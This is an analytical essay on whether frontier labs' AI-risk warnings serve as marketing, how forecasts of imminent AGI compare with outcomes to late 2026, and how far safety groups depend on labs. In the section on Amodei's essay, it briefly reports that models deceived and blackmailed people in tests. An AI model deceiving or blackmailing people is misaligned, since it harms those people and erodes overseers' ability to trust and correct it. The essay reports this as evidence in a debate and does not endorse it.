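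The labs' paid advertising is quite different from their warnings. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and help for people starting businesses. Companies offer AI to the public as a way to organise a book club or write a fan letter. If danger helped sell AI to ordinary customers, the commercials would presumably mention it. A critic can answer that the commercials are for consumers, whereas the warnings reach investors, governments and large companies, which care more about how powerful AI will become.

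### What investors made of the warnings

In the second week of September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, then put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. In the Axios article *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked analysts and investors whether this mattered.

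Naveen Sarma of the ratings agency S&P said that the warnings did not help, and that the end of civilisation rarely comes up in meetings with investors. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought they did help. He argued that if AI is a serious threat, companies and governments have to spend money on AI to defend themselves, when that spending used to be optional. He also said the attention was "what you want" before a share sale.

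Others saw risks for shareholders. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some of his peers feared the White House would respond to talk of doom by taking a stake in the company, which would dilute other shareholders' stakes. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, worried less about extinction than about an ordinary failure, like the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to customers in 2024, which wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value.

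By Kedrosky's reasoning, a warning could persuade an investor that AI is powerful and still lower the price. Suppose the investor from the earlier invented example, who gives a lab a 5% chance of a $10 trillion prize, reads a warning and raises the estimate to 6%. The lab's chance is then worth $600 billion instead of $500 billion. But if the warning also convinces the investor that the government would take a quarter of the winnings, the chance is worth only $450 billion.

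Share prices provided a second piece of evidence a few days later. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Elon Musk also supported the proposal. When trading resumed on Monday, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% and shares in the memory-chip maker SK Hynix fell more than 6%, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. The Nasdaq fell 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

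The losses were uneven, with Nvidia falling more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were starting to separate companies that need AI spending to keep growing from those that could profit by cutting it.

Investors largely ignored two Anthropic researchers who spoke about extinction, but sold shares when chief executives spoke about slowing down. They seem to have cared about how many chips the labs would buy, which is evidence against the idea that any frightening statement raises the value of AI companies. The evidence is incomplete because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed yet, so their own shares had no public price. Altman had also said that weekend that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public then, which could explain much of the fall in SoftBank's shares.

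Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would mind the calls for a slowdown. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026), he judged whether the companies were genuine by whether they would give up going public, using more computing power and training new models. "That's not what they're saying," he said. Anthropic had agreed to buy $517 billion of computing in the 11 months to August, and it went public in November.

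Luria's test is too strict as a test of sincerity, because a company can want everyone to slow down without wanting to stop alone. But it is a sensible test for investors, who need to know what the company will do.

### From knowing to intending

Altman's remark about Mythos shows that at least one lab leader understands how a warning can sell a product, and Amodei probably understands this too. Critics who call the warnings marketing still have to show that the labs would have said something different if they had gained nothing from them.

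Critics quote *The Adolescence of Technology* more than any other document, and parts of it would suit a pitch to investors. Amodei writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document the scaling laws, that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, and that models may be one or two years from building their successors without help.

Other parts of the essay are poor salesmanship. He reports that models have deceived and blackmailed people in tests, and describes training them as more like growing something than building it. He also plays down the most frightening claims. He rejects the idea that AI will inevitably seek power, complains of "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk, and says nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He says he wrote it to "jolt people awake", especially American policymakers who denied that AI posed any risk.

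The passages that suit a fundraising pitch are also necessary for the warning. Urgent preparation makes sense only if AI is powerful and close, so any honest case for it has to describe AI that way. A reader can't tell from these passages which purpose Amodei had in mind.

The New Republic looks at Amodei's proposals, which include transparency laws, research into how models work, coordination between companies and progressive taxation. It calls these reasonable but says that someone who truly expected systems capable of destabilising civilisation within a year or two would ask for more. Amodei had argued in the essay that premature or clumsy rules would cause a backlash and that stronger measures should wait for stronger evidence. By September he was making a much larger request, that the whole industry slow down, though this would apply to other companies as well as his own.

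Securities law required some of Anthropic's other warnings. A company must tell buyers of its shares what could go wrong, as DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out, so the mention of existential risk in the S-1 is weak evidence of how Anthropic wants to market itself.

### Were the warnings timed to raise money?

Seventeen days after Amodei published the January essay, Anthropic announced it had raised $30 billion. The New Republic writes that the timing was "not coincidental". How likely is such a coincidence?

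If a company announces one funding round a year, an essay published on a random date has about a 5% chance (17/365) of appearing in the 17 days before it. With three rounds a year, which is about Anthropic's recent pace, the chance of appearing in the 17 days before one of them is about 14% (51/365).

If Anthropic always published its warnings just before a funding round, the essay would be certain to appear then, which is about seven times as likely as under random timing. A reader who had put the chance of deliberate timing at 20% should then raise it to 64%, but only if they had picked out the essay before knowing when the money arrived.

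Critics picked this essay from among many statements in hindsight. If Anthropic issues five prominent warnings a year on random dates, there is a 53% chance that at least one falls within the 17 days before a funding round. Finding one such case should therefore raise the reader's estimate only from 20% to about 32%.

The length of the window also affects how many publications coincide with fundraising. If Anthropic spends 60 days negotiating each of three rounds in a year, it is raising money for 180 days, and almost half of what it publishes will appear during a negotiation.

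The actual dates give a mixed picture. This table lists some of the best-known statements by Anthropic's leaders, together with the next large sum the company raised:

| Date | Statement | Next major fundraising | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | Amodei signs the Statement on AI Risk | Amazon, up to $4 billion, 25 September 2023 | 118 |
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei warns the US Senate that AI may help people make biological weapons | The same investment | 62 |
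| 11 October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* (optimistic) | Amazon, $4 billion, 22 November 2024 | 42 |
| 11 February 2025 | Amodei calls the Paris AI summit a missed opportunity to address risks | $3.5 billion, 3 March 2025 | 20 |
| 26 January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | $30 billion, 12 February 2026 | 17 |
| May 2026 | Clark predicts that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028 | $65 billion, later in May 2026 | Under 31 |
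| Early June 2026 | *When AI builds itself* | Share sale, 19 November 2026 | About 168 |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei asks the industry to slow down | The same share sale | 68 |

One of the seven warnings falls within 17 days of a fundraising announcement, and Clark's might too. If the warnings were timed at random, about one would fall that close, and two or more would about a quarter of the time. The average gap between a warning and an announcement is a little over two months, which is also roughly what random timing would produce with three evenly spaced rounds a year.

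Small choices about what counts as fundraising could change this result. Counting SK Telecom's $100 million investment in Anthropic in August 2023 would cut the gap after the Senate hearing to about three weeks. In June 2026 Anthropic confidentially filed its draft prospectus in the same fortnight that *When AI builds itself* came out. If a confidential filing counts as fundraising, the longest gap in the table becomes one of the shortest. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published a paper about the risks, launched a new model and filed draft IPO papers in those two weeks.

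Critics could make a better argument from the same table by focusing on the statements Anthropic published in January, May and June 2026. Each came close to a funding round or a filing, and Anthropic had much more choice over their timing than over the Center for AI Safety's statement, the Senate hearing or the French government's summit, whose dates others chose. But Anthropic was raising money or preparing to sell shares for most of that half-year, so it would have been hard to publish anything at another time.

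The optimistic essays also appeared close to fundraising. *Machines of Loving Grace* came out 42 days before Amazon's investment. *The Intelligence Age*, in which Altman hardly mentioned danger, came out nine days before OpenAI announced it had raised $6.6 billion, a shorter gap than the one The New Republic noticed. A critic could argue that both the hopeful essays and the warnings are pitches, since both present AI as enormously powerful. If so, the timing of a warning is not evidence that fear in particular sells.

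### Do the usual replies work?

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that it is "demonstrably false" to call the idea of extinction from AI a corporate publicity stunt. His main argument, in testimony posted on openparliament.ca, was that people had worried about AI for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

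Krueger is right that the labs did not invent the idea, which refutes the crudest version of the marketing argument. In February 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A critic can accept this and still argue that a company may use an old idea for a new purpose. Within three months, Altman had made his fear part of a request for money, when he wrote to Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI".

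Defenders of the labs also point out that other companies have raised or earned fortunes while dismissing the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI's arrival, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has profited from the boom more than almost any other, compared AI to a microwave oven. If talk of extinction reliably raised money, we would expect these executives to use it too.

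Critics have two answers, both somewhat persuasive. First, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia already had large profits and did not need to attract investors with promises about the distant future. Second, a reputation for worrying about safety helps a company most when its competitors lack one, so the strategy could work for Anthropic without working for every company.

Mistral is harder for the critics to explain, because it is a young company that raises money from investors without warning about extinction. It was valued at €11.7 billion in September 2025, the same month Anthropic reached $183 billion. Anthropic's much higher revenue and stronger models explain that gap at least as well as the marketing argument does.

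Some of those who warn of catastrophe have made personal sacrifices to do so. Hinton gave up his job at Google. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose millions of dollars of shares so that he could criticise the company. Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, thought Hubinger's "more than 10%" was a subjective guess that nobody could verify. But he distinguished Coxon from executives who talk about risk, because Coxon had accepted damage to his career.

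Serazio counts Coxon's warning as part of the sales pitch, whatever Coxon intended. He may be right about its effect, but that is no reason to think Anthropic wanted Coxon to leave or to say what he said. A stronger answer is that an employee's sincerity does not show that the company is sincere. Frontier labs attract people who take the danger seriously, and their executives decide which of those people's worries to publicise and when.

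Newport makes a different argument, that the labs are behaving terribly whether or not they believe their own warnings. If they believe their products may destroy the economy or the human species, the only moral response, in his view, is to stop building them and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

The first half of the dilemma leaves out the Anthropic founders' argument that others would build powerful AI anyway. Krueger describes the same reasoning and thinks it is mistaken, because governments could stop the race by controlling the supply of chips. He also thinks some people in the industry want the money. People who believe AI is dangerous can still build it for either reason.

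A reader replying to Newport argued that continuing to sell a product is weak evidence that a company doesn't believe it is dangerous. Oil companies knew in the 1970s that their products were dangerous and kept selling them. But the oil companies hid what they knew, while AI companies publicise the danger. The comparison doesn't settle whether this is because publicity is profitable for AI companies and would have been ruinous for oil companies, as a critic could say, or because AI companies are more honest, as a defender could say.

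### Insincere, profitable or false?

When a surveyor who also repairs roofs tells a homeowner that the roof may collapse, the surveyor may be lying, honest and happy to have the work, or honestly mistaken. Each possibility needs different evidence. The roof may be rotten even if the surveyor is lying.

The case for insincerity depends on what lab leaders say in private and what they give up. Altman and Musk's early private emails and Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 both suggest sincerity. Neither is conclusive, and both predate the largest fundraising. People can also sincerely believe something at first and later repeat it out of habit or convenience.

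Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, argues that people who create hype are often neither honest nor lying, because they do not care whether what they say is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit. Bareis studied how ChatGPT became the centre of so much excitement, using company websites, *New York Times* articles and statements by 17 prominent people in technology, and found that talk of apocalypse was one of four elements of the hype.

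Indifference to the truth is hard to prove, but an indifferent speaker's claims will tend to change with what is useful at the time. Altman's record could be read that way. He called superhuman AI a grave threat in 2015, when he was about to seek money from a donor who feared it. In November 2023, when he ran a company with a popular product and feared regulation, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." He may simply have changed his mind after years of working with the technology. In either case, he became more optimistic as he needed more money, which is the opposite of what the marketing argument would predict.

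Bareis's method can't show that all 17 people he studied are indifferent, because public statements reveal little about what people privately care about. The 17 also have very different interests. They include Hinton, Bengio and Bostrom, who had no frontier lab to promote, and Zuckerberg and Huang, who have dismissed the danger.

The claim that the warnings are both sincere and profitable is easier to support. Singh's account of compulsory spending explains how warnings about cyberattacks can raise sales, and the attention they bring is valuable before a share sale. The profit from warnings about extinction is much less certain. Investors mostly ignored them, and some feared that the government would react to them. None of the evidence shows how much less Anthropic would have raised if Amodei had kept quiet. Its fast-growing revenue also gave investors a good reason to buy.

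The labs' motives and profits can't show that the warnings are false. Even if a memo proved that a lab had written every warning to raise its valuation, engineers would still have to find out whether its models could do what the warnings described. Hinton's and Coxon's resignations are good evidence that both men believe what they say, but whole fields of sincere experts have been wrong before. The warnings should be judged by how AI systems behave in tests and how accurate the people who predicted AGI have been so far.

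## How well have the forecasts of imminent AGI held up?

Forecasts of imminent AGI may be right even though they have helped labs raise capital and safety organisations win grants. To judge a claim's truth only by its origin is to commit the *genetic fallacy*.

A forecaster's stake in a prediction still affects how much it is worth as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within five years, and then hears a lab's chief executive predict it. If the executive would be 95% likely to make that prediction if it were true and 80% likely if it were false, the reader should raise their estimate only to 23%. A forecaster with nothing to gain might be 60% likely to make the prediction if it were true and 10% likely if it were false, which would justify raising the estimate to 60%.

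A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay by Benjamin Todd, similarly objected to its opening with the opinions of chief executives, who are "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines. He compared them to tobacco executives discussing the safety of tobacco. That motivation is a good reason to give their word little weight and to check their predictions against what happened, which is now possible for quite a few forecasts.

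### Forecasts and results

This table shows how the forecasts stood in early December 2026. *Early* means the event came before the forecast date, so the forecaster was too cautious, and *late* means it came after.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | Missed: GPT-4 could explain this in 2023 |
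| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Met in mathematics and coding, but too vague to mark overall |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | Not yet due |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054 (median) | Early, by about 28 years |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Met |
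| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce | Late: the clearest evidence comes from software work in 2026 |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible would use current language models as the central part of an AI system | Not yet due, but labs still build their best systems around them |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code in three to six months | Missed by the deadline, and apparently late |
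| Anthropic, March 2025 | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), March 2025 | 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI | No date, so impossible to mark |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI would surpass the best programmers in March 2027 | Not yet due: progress has been somewhat slower than in the scenario |
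| Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt | Schmidt's prediction of rapid progress in mathematics was "pure fantasy" | Missed |

Amodei made his forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, and added that AI might write "essentially all" code within a year. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, called the prediction bold and said thousands of jobs could be lost if it came true. After six months, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* considered the more charitable reading that Amodei had meant only Anthropic's code, and concluded that the forecast was probably wrong on that reading too.

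The technology blogger John Gruber saved Amodei's forecast for a year so that he could laugh at it, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he conceded that AI might well be producing 90% of new lines of code by then. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers this count conservative because it cannot trace all of Claude's code and some of the rest came from other automatic tools. Amodei was clearly wrong about the date, but it would have been a bigger mistake to conclude from his stake in the matter that nothing of the kind would happen.

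In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened between early 2025 and October 2026. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, and that AI experts had somewhat underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

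That is a good record over short periods, but forecasts made many years ahead have done worse. The Singularity Institute's guess that its own AI would surpass people by 2020 was wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four misses among the five forecasts it had settled by September. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists and Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be wrong.

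### The surprise in mathematics

The researchers in the December 2024 survey had all published at leading AI conferences, so ignorance of the field does not explain their error of nearly three decades. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the one on the equations of fluid flow.

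Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He says he had thought solving problems with known answers might not lead so quickly to original insights.

Even two of the people most worried about AI underestimated its progress in mathematics. In early 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance, and Paul Christiano an 8% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached it in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so the result does not prove that either man reasoned badly, but it is evidence against the idea that safety advocates always exaggerate how fast AI will improve.

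### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He had meant to continue it to AGI, but admits he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who missed the publication date could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it.

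After leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

The team has since graded its own scenario. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it estimates that progress has run at 70–90% of the predicted speed, depending on which measures it counts and how it combines them. The section on automated coding in early 2026 held up well, and Chinese models were roughly as far behind as predicted. Contrary to the scenario, however, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading labs were less secure against attackers than OpenBrain. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem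 had not risen as the team expected.

Revenue, by contrast, exceeded the forecast. Todd notes that the largest AI company was forecast to have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

The team's forecasts have moved in both directions. In late 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the new forecast put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said the press coverage contained substantial errors. The midpoint of Kokotajlo's forecast was already later than 2027 when *AI 2027* came out, so readers who took 2027 as a firm date exaggerated the later change.

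By April 2026 he had shortened his forecast again. The AI Futures Project reported that his median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The team's later update moved the date slightly earlier.

The simplest version of the team's calculation uses *uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers at a lab work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

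The estimated wait depends heavily on the inputs. It is about 44 months if uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, and 15 months if uplift is 2 and the doubling time is three and a half months. The evidence for fast doubling comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity, and the team thinks the staff probably overestimate it.

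Kokotajlo was struck that separate calculations based on uplift, revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete gave nearly the same date. The agreement is less impressive because the same person estimated the inputs to all three. The team acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen figures that supported its existing views, though it tried to choose them before looking at the results.

### What can AI do in late 2026?

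The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that took people about four minutes. Two years later, its successor could complete 12-hour tasks, and METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the tests could measure. Agents can therefore often finish work that would take a programmer a day or more.

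These figures are for tasks that a model completes half the time. At 80% reliability, Mythos Preview's limit was three hours and six minutes. If a project consisted of ten tasks of that length and nobody caught the errors, it would succeed only 11% of the time. Agents can check their work and try again, so the real figure may be much higher, but a person who needs dependable results still has to supervise them.

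Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much work with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

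The results on research are more relevant to the question of AGI. In one standard test, Claude has to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

In another experiment, agents looked for ways to let a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

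Claude is weaker at judging what to do next. Anthropic found 129 points in real research sessions where the researcher had made an unhelpful choice, and asked models to suggest a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

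This limits how much faster AI can make research as a whole. If choosing and judging experiments takes a tenth of a researcher's time, making everything else instant would speed the researcher up only tenfold. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

In November 2026, AI produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. People still set the research agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof, which it can't do for a business strategy or a treaty.

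These achievements refute the claim that current methods could not produce original mathematics or do long stretches of skilled work, but they do not show that AI can match people across all cognitive work. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on economic growth or employment, as most forecasters expected. An AI that could cheaply do any desk job would probably have changed both, although companies might take years to adopt it.

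Anthropic's deadline for a "country of geniuses" is now very close. In 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called the prediction very unlikely to come true, but considered such AI more likely than not within ten years. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but needs people to choose its problems, and is often wrong about what to try next, meets only part of Anthropic's description.

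### When do forecasters now expect AGI?

DeepMind's founders expect AGI much sooner than most outside experts do. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Hassabis had brought his forecast forward. Hassabis proposes an "Einstein Test", in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest answers on AGI from the wider panel that Murphy and colleagues described.

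| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Over 50%, provisionally 65%, before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Even odds within about two and a half years, if nobody slows development |
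| Panel of experts, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% by 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |
| Panel of superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% by 2100, with a median of 2047 if it happens |

The panel's 2050 estimate assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so it implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039, 50% by around 2057 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they multiply the median answers to two separate questions. The panel was also predicting when most of its members would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after it arrived.

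The panel's short-term forecasts have underestimated AI progress. It expected the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of just over three hours for Mythos Preview. The panel answered months before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, and some members have presumably changed their minds since.

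Todd's rule of thumb would stretch Hassabis's forecast of two to three years to two to nine years, or between 2028 and 2035. But the rule comes from forecasts measured in months, and there is no good reason to expect the same error in forecasts of several years.

Anthropic has also compared its staff's expectations with the public's. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, against 5% of US workers.

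The survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, and they saw a similar link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. The researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to estimate US economic growth in 2030. The median estimate was 5.4% for adults and 17.1% for employees. Even the lower figure is about twice the usual US rate.

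Anthropic's employees may know something the public doesn't, since they use its models all day and often before anyone else. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff but only 26% of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. But many employees own shares in the company, and people who expect AI to transform science are more likely to apply for a job there. The 91% figure is good evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe, but it doesn't come from a survey of independent experts. They may turn out to be right very early on the narrow question, because a Millennium Prize problem was solved a month after the survey. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but solving one of these problems is arguably a comparable achievement.

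### Why is the record hard to score?

*2025 in AI predictions* argues that the term "AGI" becomes less useful over time. Legg's minimal AGI could arrive in 2027 and the panel's version in 2050 without either forecast being wrong. A lab could then announce AGI under the easier definition while sceptics deny it under the harder one.

Changing milestones also make revisions look larger or smaller than they are. *AI 2027* predicted a "superhuman coder", but the team now forecasts the slightly less demanding automated coder, so a date that moves closer may partly reflect an easier target. Sceptics' forecasts have the same problem. By the time LeCun's five years are up, most AI systems may combine a language model with proof checkers, search tools and other programs, and people could argue about which part was central. The AAAI survey had 475 respondents, and its "current approaches" meant those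 of early 2025. If AGI arrives through methods the labs have added since, the 76% could say they were right.

The record also depends on which forecasters are scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's forecasts for the year, most of whom had found the survey through a newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from this above 10%. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but far too low on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion rather than the predicted $16 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

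In the survey, people who expected AGI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. Some forecasters with long timelines expect rapid progress on benchmarks but doubt that benchmarks are good evidence of whether AI can replace workers. Accuracy about 2025 is therefore weak evidence of who is right about AGI.

Forecasters who turn out to be right also get more attention, even if they were lucky. If 200 people publish detailed forecasts and each has a 2% chance of being roughly right by luck, about four will be, and journalists will interview those four about what comes next. Kokotajlo has now made two forecasts that held up fairly well, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but many people who made similar forecasts in 2021 and were wrong have been forgotten.

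Investment may also have helped some forecasts come true. Aschenbrenner assumed that labs would keep tripling their computing power every year, and investors who believed forecasts like his paid for that growth. Epoch AI notes that the labs have some people whose job is to raise scores on a single coding benchmark. The *AI 2027* team gave a talk at OpenAI within weeks of publishing a story about how a lab might automate its own research.

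Whether AGI arrives because of the forecasts or in spite of them makes no difference to someone who fears AGI, but it matters to someone who wants to know how long the trend will last. Anthropic lists shortages of chips and electricity among the things that could stop the trend, and a fall in investment would make both harder to overcome. If the labs agreed to slow down, as some of their leaders have proposed, even a good forecast could be wrong about the date. Kokotajlo's team now states that its forecasts apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This condition clarifies the forecasts, but after a slowdown nobody could tell whether they had been right.

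## Does safety work depend on frontier labs for money, staff and access?

METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, produces some of the best public evidence on how near AGI is. But in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos to selected organisations, METR could test it only because Anthropic agreed. Some other safety groups depend on grants from people who invested in frontier labs, and nearly all of them recruit from the same small pool of researchers as the labs.

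A safety organisation's independence depends on who pays it, where its staff come from and go next, who lets it examine the models, and who chooses the questions it studies. It can be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, a tenured professor doesn't need a lab's money but may never see an unreleased model. A lab's own safety team can see almost everything, but it works for the company it may need to criticise.

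Dependence can affect judgement without making anyone dishonest. A researcher with one large donor may put off a project that would annoy the donor, while believing, perhaps correctly, that another project is more useful. Someone who hopes to join a lab next year has a reason to soften criticism of future colleagues. An evaluator who will need access again in six months may give the lab the benefit of the doubt. A scientist who can study only what a lab lets outsiders measure may stop thinking about questions that need other data.

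If dependence on a company makes an evaluator lean slightly in its favour, the leaning is hard to detect. Suppose an evaluation involves 20 close judgement calls. A neutral evaluator would decide ten in the company's favour on average, and a slightly dependent one would decide 12. But the neutral evaluator would also favour the company 12 or more times in about a quarter of evaluations, so readers couldn't tell from one report which kind of evaluator had written it.

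### How lab shares become safety funding

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That share was worth $112 billion at the IPO offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne. They would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a Public Benefit Fund.

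It is unclear how much of this will go to AI safety, since charities that work on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. If the founders spread their gifts over 20 years and gave a fifth to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year from them, over three-fifths of what its main funders were forecast to give in 2026. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe".

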